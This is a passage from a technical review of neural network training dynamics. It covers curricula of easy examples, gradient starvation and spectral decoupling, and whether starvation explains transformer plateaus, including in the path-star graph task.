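
x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇

adds one, two and then four new inputs, so its leap is 4. The conjectured number of training steps grows like d^(L−1), or like d when L is 1.

With d inputs, a product of four of them has a leap of 4 and should take about d³ steps to learn. Adding the product of two of those four to the target lowers the leap to 2, which should cut the time to about d steps. For 100 inputs, that reduces the time from a million steps to a hundred, ignoring constants. In an experiment with 100 inputs, a network learned a sum of four terms with successive leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the loss dropped separately for each term.

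The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with a restricted training procedure, but not for transformers. The extra terms also change the task, because adding x₁ to the target rewards the network for learning x₁. A transformer gets no such reward when it has to compare two digits without a label for the comparison.

### Easy examples as a curriculum

Easy examples can supply the missing reward without changing the final task. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of lookups that alternate between facts in the input and facts the model must learn. For example, the input might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model must have learned that a quarterback plays football.

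A transformer needs only log₂k + 1 layers for a chain with k lookups of each kind, because each new layer can join two shorter chains into one twice as long. But Wang and colleagues prove that learning this from long chains alone takes an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. Their proof covers any method that relies on approximate averages over the data, a standard model of gradient descent. If the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the growth is only polynomial. The short chains can come first or all lengths can be mixed together, so including easy examples matters more than their order.

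*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for simplified transformers rewarded only for a correct final answer. They learned to follow a chain to its end if enough examples started near the end. Without such examples, their behaviour stayed essentially the same even after exponentially long training.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), human participants had to learn a simple rule with exceptions. Those already following the simple rule had a 30.4% chance of mastering the exceptions in the next block of trials, compared with 11.5% for those who weren't. Part of this difference may be because attentive participants were better at learning both. But starting with simple examples also made people less likely to stay with the simple rule, which suggests that learning it first helped.

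More easy data is not always better, though. Chen and colleagues suggest that easy examples early in training may encourage simplistic strategies, and that this could be why curricula rarely help large models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that language models reached a lower validation loss when trained on a larger share of difficult examples. That might be because easy features had been delaying the learning of harder ones, or simply because the models got more training on what they had not yet learned.

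### Parts to keep and parts to undo

A simple solution helps a network learn the full one when it trains a part that the full solution needs and that would otherwise get little signal, but hinders it when it moves weights to values that the network later has to reverse. Simplicity alone does not determine which happens. In the staircase functions, to find x₂ the network needs the units that respond to x₁. With the bigram rule, a first layer that looks at the current token has to change before the network can reach the full solution.

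A partial solution can both help and delay a better one, in different parts of the same network. In Reddy's small model of an induction head, guessing among the labels in the sequence strengthened the output, which had to happen before the attention layers could learn. The unigram rule could help a full transformer in the same way. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model cannot show this benefit, because its output is correct from the start and only the attention has to be learned.

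Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found both cooperation and competition between two strategies in a two-layer transformer. As in their earlier Omniglot experiments, the model saw two labelled characters and had to label a third. This time, each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept its label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label of the matching character, or remember the right label and look for it in the sequence. It learned to copy first and later switched to remembering.

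The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, the models behaved almost as before. The two strategies share this layer, and copying could emerge quickly only because remembering, the slower strategy, was developing at the same time. The strategies conflict in the first layer, where heads attend to the previous token for copying but to the current token for remembering. When the query was the same image as its match in the sequence, rather than another drawing of the same character, the model no longer favoured remembering in the long run, and copying persisted.

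## Gradient starvation and how it differs from a plateau

A simple feature can also keep a network from learning a better one by leaving almost no error to learn from. This effect, gradient starvation, follows from the shape of the loss. Suppose a classifier has two possible labels, +1 and −1, and the sign of its output gives its answer. The margin m of an example is the output times the correct label, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

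L = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and every gradient from an example contains this factor. Its size is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, a second feature learns from that example about 75 times more slowly than it would have at m = 0.

### A common feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for frequent features that hold back rarer ones. In their analysis, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction q of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one identifies the class with certainty. If α and β are the strengths with which a hidden unit detects the common and the rare feature, and z is the unit's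 output weight, then

dα/dt = qz/(1 + e^(z(α+β))) + (1 − q)z/(1 + e^(zα))

dβ/dt = qz/(1 + e^(z(α+β)))

The rare feature's equation has α in the denominator, so the signal for learning that feature shrinks as the network learns the common one. Suppose training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about every example of the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if 10% of those examples contain the rare feature, the network's confidence in an input that has only the rare feature is at most 72%. If 1% contain it, the limit is 52%, barely better than a guess.

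Rarity alone doesn't explain this. With q = 0.1, z held at 1, and α and β starting at zero, the same amount of training would bring the network's confidence in the rare feature to about 99.9% if that feature appeared just as often but never together with the common one.

They also brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a dataset. A network trained on these pictures scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on the originals. They conclude that brightness, as the most frequent feature, starved the others. The experiment clearly shows that the network relied on brightness, but brightness is also a large and simple signal, so its frequency may not be the reason.

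### The formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. It applies to a linearised network, one so wide that its output stays nearly linear in its weights throughout training. The labels are again +1 and −1, and the loss includes weight decay:

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ is the change in the weights since the start, and the margins are Mθ for a fixed matrix M. The singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ splits this matrix into perpendicular features. Row j of Vᵀ is feature j, s_j is its strength, and column j of U shows how much of it each example contains. The network's response to feature j is the sum of the margins, weighted by those amounts:

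z_j = Σᵢ U_ij mᵢ

Let z_j* be the response at the optimum, where the gradient is zero. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j.

Their theorem concerns two examples and two features. Each example consists mostly of its own feature, with a small amount δ of overlap:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
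| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

If feature 1 is the stronger feature and δ is small and positive, making feature 1 even stronger lowers z₂*. This happens because feature 1 also raises the margin of example 2, which provides most of the signal for feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a larger overlap, replacing δ with 0.6 and the square root with 0.8. With λ = 1 and s₂ = 2, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 increases z₁* from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces z₂* from 0.21 to 0.16.

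This definition concerns the state a network reaches at the end of training, not how long it takes to get there. Starvation in this sense also depends on the loss function. With squared error, a linearised network learns perpendicular features independently, so none can starve another.

A later proof drops the assumption of linearity. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose labels are the XOR of two inputs, while a third input almost always matches the label. The network learns this shortcut exponentially fast, and the resulting large margins suppress the XOR feature. The shortcut still dominates even when the network has seen enough data to learn XOR had the shortcut been absent.

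The proof requires the shortcut to fail on a share of examples that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too. This makes sense because the examples the shortcut gets wrong keep a high loss. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves an average loss of at least 0.325 nats, while one that is right 99.9% of the time can leave as little as 0.008. Similarly, Qiu, Kuang and Goel found in *Complexity Matters* (2024) that stronger or simpler shortcuts slowed learning of the intended feature, but that networks could still learn it fully without forgetting the shortcut.

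### Two moons and a penalty on the output

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate gradient starvation on the two-moon problem, in which a network has to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line can separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, with a margin of only 0.1, the network relies on horizontal position and ignores vertical position. Its loss is close to zero, but the boundary runs very near some of the points. Longer training, Adam, dropout and weight decay do not restore the curved boundary.

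Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. Because the labels are +1 and −1, the squared output equals the squared margin, and the loss becomes

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)Σᵢ mᵢ²

Weight decay penalizes a response of z_j by (λ/2)z_j²/s_j², so raising a margin through a strong feature adds the least penalty. The new penalty is (λ/2)z_j², whatever the feature's strength. Each example then has its own optimal margin m, given by λm = σ(−m), which doesn't depend on the other examples. In the two-example illustration, λ = 0.1 gives z₁* = 2.29 and z₂* = 0.33 for every value of s₁.

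Pezeshki and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason. A network can reduce the loss on an example by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also makes the network more confident about all the other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty.

On two moons, spectral decoupling restored a curved boundary with a larger margin. The table shows accuracy in three image experiments.

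| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered photographs | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs altered to fool the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, with colour misleading | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the network has to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, and the network did worst on them after ordinary training. This result fits gradient starvation well, since the hair is visible in every picture but gender is often enough to predict its colour.

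The coloured digits are weaker evidence. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Even a network that had learned both features perfectly would follow the colour whenever they disagreed and score about 10% on the test, so its failure would not be a sign of starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues found that their network had still learned the colour but was less confident in it, so the shape outweighed it.

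### How well the remedy holds up

The results also depend on careful tuning. For the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test images and applied the penalty only after 450 ordinary training steps. For CelebA they used a more complicated penalty with four adjustable numbers.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, found that the results of spectral decoupling depend heavily on the network's starting weights. On the coloured digits, it reached 49.8% from random weights, 65.5% after ordinary pretraining, and 69.8% from a network prepared to represent many different features. A network that initially used only the digit's shape drifted back towards colour when trained with the penalty. The penalty seems better at rebalancing features a network already has than at creating missing ones.

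Better tuning of ordinary training also narrows its gap with spectral decoupling. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), worst-group accuracy on CelebA, averaged over two runs, was 72.8% with ordinary training and 81.4% with spectral decoupling. The gain was about 9 points, compared with 43 in the original experiment. It was about 10 points on both a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds and a set of online comments.

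The medical results are mixed. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on images from another medical centre. In a test with an artificial shortcut, the simple form of the penalty did not help. The more complicated form raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, but only after extensive tuning on the test data, and small changes to the settings removed much of the gain.

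They also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. When most of the negative examples came from one medical centre, performance fell by about the same amount with and without spectral decoupling. They suspect that the method's benefits came from handling differences between images better rather than from avoiding shortcuts.

Puli and colleagues accept that spectral decoupling works but dispute the explanation. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with one large input that matched the label 90% of the time, a smaller one that always matched it, and 298 noise inputs. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but the model did worse than chance on test data where the large input was usually wrong. It had relied on the large input and used the noise to memorise the training examples where that input was wrong.

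Their explanation is that when a linear model can fit every example, logistic training approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large input needs only a small weight. A penalty on the outputs pushes the margins towards equality, and if they were all equal, the model could use only the input that was always right. Puli and colleagues show that Pezeshki and colleagues' theory does not cover this task because one of its assumptions fails, yet spectral decoupling still helps. The success of spectral decoupling is therefore not strong evidence that starvation caused the original problem.

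### Other meanings of the term

Some recent papers use "gradient starvation" in its original sense or close to it. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses the term for one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) uses it in a fairly similar way for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as images, where the dominant kind reduces the shared error so quickly that the weaker one gets little gradient. Its experiments also cover gradients that weaken as they pass through many layers, which is a different problem.

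Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, use "gradient starvation" only for what is usually called vanishing gradients. In their account, the gradient k layers below the top is about e^(−k/τ) times the gradient at the top, where τ grows with the network's width. This weakens the signal for everything an early layer could learn, whether or not another feature already predicts the answer.

*OMP* (2025), a robot-control paper, uses the term "gradient starvation" for an effect of squared error. When the target movement is tiny, so is the part of the gradient that corrects the predicted movement's direction. This is more like slow learning along a direction of low curvature, as near a saddle point, and it happens regardless of what else the network has learned.

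Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) say in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that starvation occurs in language models when common, easy tokens take up most of the gradient and leave little for rare, difficult ones. In the strict sense, though, a feature is starved only when an easier feature lowers the loss on the same prediction. A difficult token that the model gets wrong still has a high loss, and easy tokens contribute little to the gradient once their loss is near zero.

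*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term in a sense even further from the original. In this type of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the question gives no gradient. With four answers per question, this happened in 69% of 800 groups, and in most of those every answer was wrong. The all-right case resembles the original starvation because no error remains, but in the all-wrong case the model still has to learn how to answer the question.

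Simplicity bias describes which rule a network learns, not why it learns it. Gradient starvation is one possible mechanism for it, but either can occur without the other. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the two competing inputs were equally simple but differed in size and reliability. In Shah and colleagues' slab data, the complex feature had a weak signal from the start, before the simple feature could have starved it.

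### Three tests

Gradient starvation in the strict sense requires a low loss on the examples that contain the missing feature, whereas on a plateau the loss on those examples is still high. In Gopalani and Hu's moving-window sum task, a model that guesses evenly among the 17 possible answers gives the right one a probability of 1/17, so the error at that output is 16/17, or 0.94. The error for a two-label example with a margin of 5 is only 0.0067. Little of the large error signal on a plateau reaches the weights that need to change. Very small weights elsewhere in the network can shrink it, or errors on different examples can cancel, as they do near the bigram rule.

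Three tests help to tell starvation and a plateau apart:

| Test | Starvation | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining training loss on examples with the missing feature | Close to zero | Well above the lowest possible loss |
| Training without the easy feature | The network learns the missing feature much sooner | Little change, unless the partial solution was an obstacle |
| Much longer training | Very little further learning | Often a sudden drop in the loss |

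The average loss over all the data can be misleading in the loss test. An easy feature that solves 70% of the examples can starve other features on those examples, while the remaining 30% still have a high loss and provide a signal. The training loss matters more than the test loss because a network gets little gradient from exceptions it has memorised.

Removing the easy feature is informative only if the rest of the task stays the same. LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting meets this condition, because the labels are still the XOR of the same two inputs after the shortcut is removed. But faster learning without the easy feature does not by itself prove starvation. Edelman and colleagues' transformers also learned faster when the unigram rule was not useful, even though that rule had left plenty of loss to reduce.

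Longer training helps a starved feature very little because its signal keeps shrinking. If a single feature of size 1 drives the margin and the learning rate is 1, the margin grows roughly like ln t and the error factor σ(−m) falls like 1/t. The error factors from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 then sum to only about 6.9. They would sum to about 500,000 if the factor stayed at 0.5, as it does when a model is stuck guessing between two labels. This fits the results of Puli and colleagues, whose model still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues' stalled transformers, by contrast, solved their main task with enough training.

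A run that never improves is harder to classify as starved or on a plateau, since some plateaus outlast any practical amount of training. The remaining loss is then the better guide. At a training loss of 10⁻⁹, almost no loss is left to drive further learning, but a network stuck at ln 2 on a task it could solve perfectly may still be on a plateau.

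## Does gradient starvation cause transformer plateaus?

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) makes the most direct argument that gradient starvation causes transformer plateaus. It proposes that a transformer learns local patterns first, and that the gradient from these patterns suppresses the signal for long-range dependencies until the model suddenly learns them. Its main example is computer code, where local patterns and long-range dependencies are easy to separate. In the line `LET v1 = 5 ;`, the tokens `LET`, `=` and `;` form a local syntactic pattern, while the link between `v1` and a later `RETURN v1` is a long-range dependency.

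The argument has five steps:

1. The loss curves more steeply along the weight directions that serve syntax than along those that serve dependencies.
2. The steep directions supply most of the gradient, so the model learns syntax first.
3. Attention settles almost entirely on syntax tokens.
4. The signal for attending to the right token shrinks exponentially with the gap between its score and the leading syntax token's score.
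5. Once the model has learned the syntax, this hold weakens and the model learns the dependency abruptly.

Step 4 follows from the derivative of softmax. If a syntax token has nearly all the attention, the gradient for the right token's score is at most about

2C · e^(−gap)

where C is a limit on how strongly the loss responds to any attention weight. The exponential is 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. The other steps need evidence from real training runs.

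### Gradients in a small code model

Zhao and Du trained a four-layer transformer on short programs and measured the gradients for the embeddings of syntax tokens and variables. Early in training, the variables' gradients were small even though the loss was high. They rose sharply at the transition.

This pattern supports gradient starvation less than it seems to. Early in training, the gradients for variables were about the same size as those for syntax tokens, but step 2 predicts much larger gradients for syntax. Small gradients at a high loss also occur near any saddle point. The high loss counts against starvation in the strict sense, according to the loss test for telling starvation from a plateau.

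Three interventions give more direct evidence. The model learned the dependency sooner when Zhao and Du blocked the gradients to the syntax tokens' embeddings. It also left the plateau much earlier when they deleted the syntax markers from the programs, and deleting common function words had a similar effect in a small natural-language task. Adding random noise to the variables' gradients delayed learning.

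The noise result is weak evidence, because noisy gradients would slow learning under almost any explanation. Deleting the markers, like removing the unigram signal from Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, changes more than one thing. For example, "LET v1 = 5 ;" shrinks from five tokens to two. If the whole program becomes shorter, each remaining token starts with a larger share of the attention. A larger starting share shortens the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, even though that model has no competing syntax.

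Blocking the syntax gradients is the best of the three tests because it leaves the programs unchanged. But the model trained with AdamW, so blocking the gradients to one token's embedding doesn't directly enlarge the steps for another's, and the benefit must be indirect. For example, syntax tokens whose embeddings stay near their random starting values might attract less attention, which would support step 3 more than step 2. All these runs on code used the same random seed, so some of the difference in timing could be chance.

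### Why a large gradient need not starve a small one

The theory behind step 2 treats the loss as a quadratic function near its minimum. A two-number version is

L = ½x² + ½ · 0.01 · y²

Let x be the error in the syntax and y the error in the dependency, both starting at 1. The gradient is (x, 0.01y), so syntax at first supplies a component 100 times as large. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

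dx/dt = −x

dy/dt = −0.01y

The second equation doesn't contain x, so the error y halves after ln 2/0.01, or about 69 units of time, whether x is 1, 1,000 or 0. Removing the syntax would not make the model learn the dependency any faster. Dominance alone makes the dependency slow to learn, but it doesn't cause gradient starvation. This kind of loss also can't produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop, because each error shrinks fastest at the start.

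In practice, several features of training can link the two directions:

- **A shared learning rate.** Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the example, a rate of 1 works, and y halves in 69 steps. If the syntax curvature were 100 instead of 1, the rate would have to stay below 0.02, and at a rate of 0.01 y would take about 6,900 steps to halve. But this limit depends on the curvature, not on the remaining error, so it doesn't go away just because the model has learned the syntax.
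- **Gradient clipping.** Many training runs shrink the whole gradient when its length passes a threshold. If the syntax gradient has a length of 10 and the threshold is 1, the step along y also becomes ten times smaller. This effect does end when the syntax error falls, so it comes closest to the story in step 5.
- **Adaptive scaling.** If x and y are separate weights, Adam nearly removes the difference in speed. If the same weights serve both, a large or noisy syntax gradient shrinks the steps for the dependency too.

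A fair test of starvation would therefore remove the syntax error while keeping the step sizes fixed, and see whether the dependency develops sooner.

The evidence for step 1 comes from the wrong point in training. Zhao and Du moved the weights of a trained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a distance of 0.2 in different directions. The loss rose by about 1.4 along syntax directions and by less than 0.2 along dependency directions, which suggests that its curvature is at least seven times greater along syntax directions. They did not measure curvature during a plateau, when the loss may curve downward along the direction that matters, as it did in Sahasrabudhe's small transformer.

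Some plateaus persist after the competing gradients have nearly vanished. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a transformer that quickly learned the digits at the two ends of an eight-digit product. The gradients for those digits then fell to nearly zero, leaving the four middle digits as almost the only source of gradient, yet the loss on the middle digits stayed on a plateau. A larger model plateaued too. The paper attributes this to missing long-range connections, an explanation that fits slow attention learning better than competition from easy digits.

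### Saturated attention or even attention

Steps 3 and 4 don't depend on the quadratic theory, since softmax makes positions compete directly for attention. Saturation is nearly the opposite of the problem in Hoffmann and colleagues' two-step tasks, where attention within the digit regions was too even, but either can leave the right token with very little attention. In a sequence of 48 tokens, even attention gives each token a weight of 0.021. A saturated head gives the right token about the same weight if its score is 3.9 below the highest score.

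Zhao and Du measured the total attention that the last layer gave to syntax tokens and to the variables it had to use. Accuracy rose quickly as the variables began to receive more attention than the syntax tokens. However, a high total for syntax doesn't prove saturation. In "LET v1 = 5 ;", three of the five tokens are syntax, so even attention would give them 60%.

The largest attention weight in each head and the entropy of the attention weights, both measured during the plateau, would be much more informative. Entropy is high when attention is spread out. With 48 tokens, it is 3.87 nats if attention is even and about 0.09 nats if one token gets 99% and the others share the rest equally.

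Raising the softmax temperature would test the cause of a plateau, since it should shorten one caused by saturation and lengthen one caused by even attention. Hoffmann and colleagues' transformer succeeded less often at higher temperatures, but nobody seems to have run this test on Zhao and Du's programs. Because temperature also affects how fast the attention scores change, a well-controlled experiment would adjust the query and key learning rates to compensate.

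It is also unclear why a saturated head would shift its attention away from the syntax token. With two positions, the gradients for their scores are equal and opposite, so the gradient lowering the syntax token's score is as small as the one raising the other token's score. Zhao and Du suggest that conflicting patterns or regularisation weaken the head's attention to the syntax token, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of either.

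### Pythia and two fine-tuned models

To look for the same process in a language model, Zhao and Du examined seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M. They defined a target matrix that links the use of a variable to its source, and compared it with the gradient for the query and key weights. Their alignment ratio, the squared cosine of the angle between the two, is 1 when the gradient points along the target and 0 when they are perpendicular. The ratio began near zero, rose briefly at step 5,000, fell again, and then increased steadily from step 20,000.

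The expected ratio for two unrelated 768 by 768 matrices is only about 1 in 590,000, so a ratio near zero doesn't mean that syntax is suppressing anything. The definition is also inconsistent, since the appendix uses the attention weights, which show what attention has already learned, instead of their gradient, which shows which way training is pushing it. Neither version shows whether the loss on these dependencies was on a plateau.

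Zhao and Du then fine-tuned two already trained models to fill in a missing variable name in real code. Their method rewards eight selected heads for attending to the variable's definition. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a method that rewards sharper attention regardless of where it goes.

| Model and language | Original score | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharper attention | Attention to the definition |
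|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

The gains over the original models are at least twice those of ordinary fine-tuning, but these scores do not measure plateaus. Directing a head's attention should help whether that attention was saturated, too even or slow to learn. The method also gives variable names five times the usual weight in the loss, so some of the gain may come from that weighting rather than from attention.

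### A path with one difficult step

There is a stronger case for strict starvation in a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A graph has several separate arms leading out from a start node. The model sees the graph's edges in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path. For example:

Edges: 3→6, 5→2, 8→1, 5→7, 2→8, 7→3

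Start: 5. Goal: 6

Answer: 5, 7, 3, 6

The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 2 or to 7, and it is easiest to make by working backwards from the goal. Node 6 comes after 3, and 3 comes after 7, so the path must go from 5 to 7.

Language models normally train with teacher forcing, meaning they see the correct earlier tokens when predicting each new one. Here, this makes every step after the first decision easy. Given 5 and 7, the model only has to find the edge that leaves 7 and copy its other end, much as an induction head would. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

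The models learned this edge lookup but not the first decision. The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which doesn't use ordinary attention, on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d for d arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

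At the later nodes, this fits the strict definition of starvation. The edge lookup and the backward search predict the same tokens, but the lookup is easier to learn. Once the lookup gives the right node a probability of 0.999, the error is only 0.001, which leaves almost no signal from that node for learning the backward search. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly describes the failure as gradient starvation.

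At the first decision, by contrast, plenty of error remains, since a model that guesses between two arms has a loss of ln 2 and an error of 0.5. But the model gets no help from the later nodes, which could have trained the backward search one step at a time. If a search takes l steps and each step has C possible rules, there are Cˡ combinations to try, or 10,000 for ten rules and four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a partly correct combination does not lower the loss. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the lookup, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning the parity of all the bits in an input.

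Starvation at the later nodes can therefore contribute to a plateau at the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan's runs don't show a lasting plateau in the training loss, because their models eventually memorised the first decision for every training graph. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) prevented this memorisation by drawing new graphs throughout training. The models still did no better than chance after 100 million examples, even on graphs with nine nodes.

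### Hiding or reversing the answer

If the lookup takes away useful training signal, preventing the lookup should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with uninformative ones during training but kept the full path as the target. On some of the smaller graphs, the model then learned the task. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first and the first decision last, which suggests that it learned the backward search step by step. On most graphs, however, this version was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data.

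Writing the path in reverse made the task easy, even for small models trained from scratch, because each step then needed only an edge lookup, with no decision to make. So the networks could follow the edges backwards when each step had its own target.

Hu and colleagues used a different extra signal. Their model has a second encoder that reads the end of the sequence, and the model is also trained to predict the token just before that ending. It solved graphs with five arms of five nodes and two arms of twenty, while ordinary transformers chose an arm at random. Removing either the second encoder or the extra prediction reduced accuracy to chance.

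Predicting several future tokens at once also helps, though not reliably on larger graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms of five nodes each by having the model predict one additional token at each step. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models predicting four tokens still failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes, but a model that learned the order of the upcoming tokens solved the task perfectly.

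### Is the lookup really the obstacle?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, removed the easy predictions and trained the model only on the first decision. All 11 runs failed for each number of arms from two to five. The first decision is just as hard without the lookup, so the lookup does not block it directly.

This doesn't rule out starvation at the later nodes. Training on the first decision alone removes the lookup, but it also removes the later targets that could have taught the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan's hidden-answer version is a better comparison because it keeps those targets and makes the lookup impossible. It worked on some graphs, so the later targets can be useful when the model doesn't fit them with the lookup.

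Even so, removing the lookup is not necessary. In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund sometimes used an earlier node in the arm as the goal during training. Ordinary transformers with teacher forcing then learned the original task on small graphs, even though the edge lookup still worked just as well. When the goal is next to the start, the first step is the goal itself, and when it is two steps away, the model needs only one backward step. These easier cases help the model learn the full search, like the short chains in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

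Hu and colleagues had tried a similar change without success. Frydenlund found that the method was much less reliable under the original conditions, with a fixed set of graphs and the goal given after the edges. It solved the task in 3 of 20 runs under those conditions. Mixing graphs of different sizes or training on certain branching trees also made the task learnable. All the methods worked less well on larger graphs.

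Another experiment suggests that the hard part is joining the edges, not choosing between arms. Before answering, the model had to list each arm's first and last nodes together. It solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Models could correctly name an arm's first node but not its last, even though finding the last node only required following edges, with no choice to make.

Huang and colleagues separate the lookup from the rest of the problem in another way. Their trees branch at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Models that predicted one token at a time began to learn when given more data, as expected if the lookup had been starving the search. But each later branch is a shorter version of the first decision, so the trees also provide easier examples, which could also explain the result.

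Predicting several tokens still gave better results on the trees in most settings, so its benefit does not come only from preventing the lookup. Huang and colleagues analysed why in a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, even if the second layer has not yet learned its part. The second layer can then find the node before the goal. With ordinary next-token training, each layer's training signal depends on the other layer, as in the product model of induction heads. This dependence would cause some delay even if no easier feature had already reduced the error.

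The difficulty of the first decision also depends on where the model stores the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to memorise the edges of one fixed graph in their weights, and then to name the first node of a path given its end. The models reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even though they had no targets for the later nodes. They had learned similar embeddings for nodes in the same arm, so finding the first node no longer required a long backward search. Losing the signal from later steps need not cause a plateau if the model can make the first decision easy in another way.

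It is uncertain whether this happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that it could affect story writing. In a story that runs from a conflict through a backstory to a resolution, the author may need to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. During training, a model can predict the resolution from the text before it, so the resolution no longer helps teach the model to plan the backstory. Frydenlund doubts that the problem would be as severe in complex tasks, because small changes to the graph task made it learnable.
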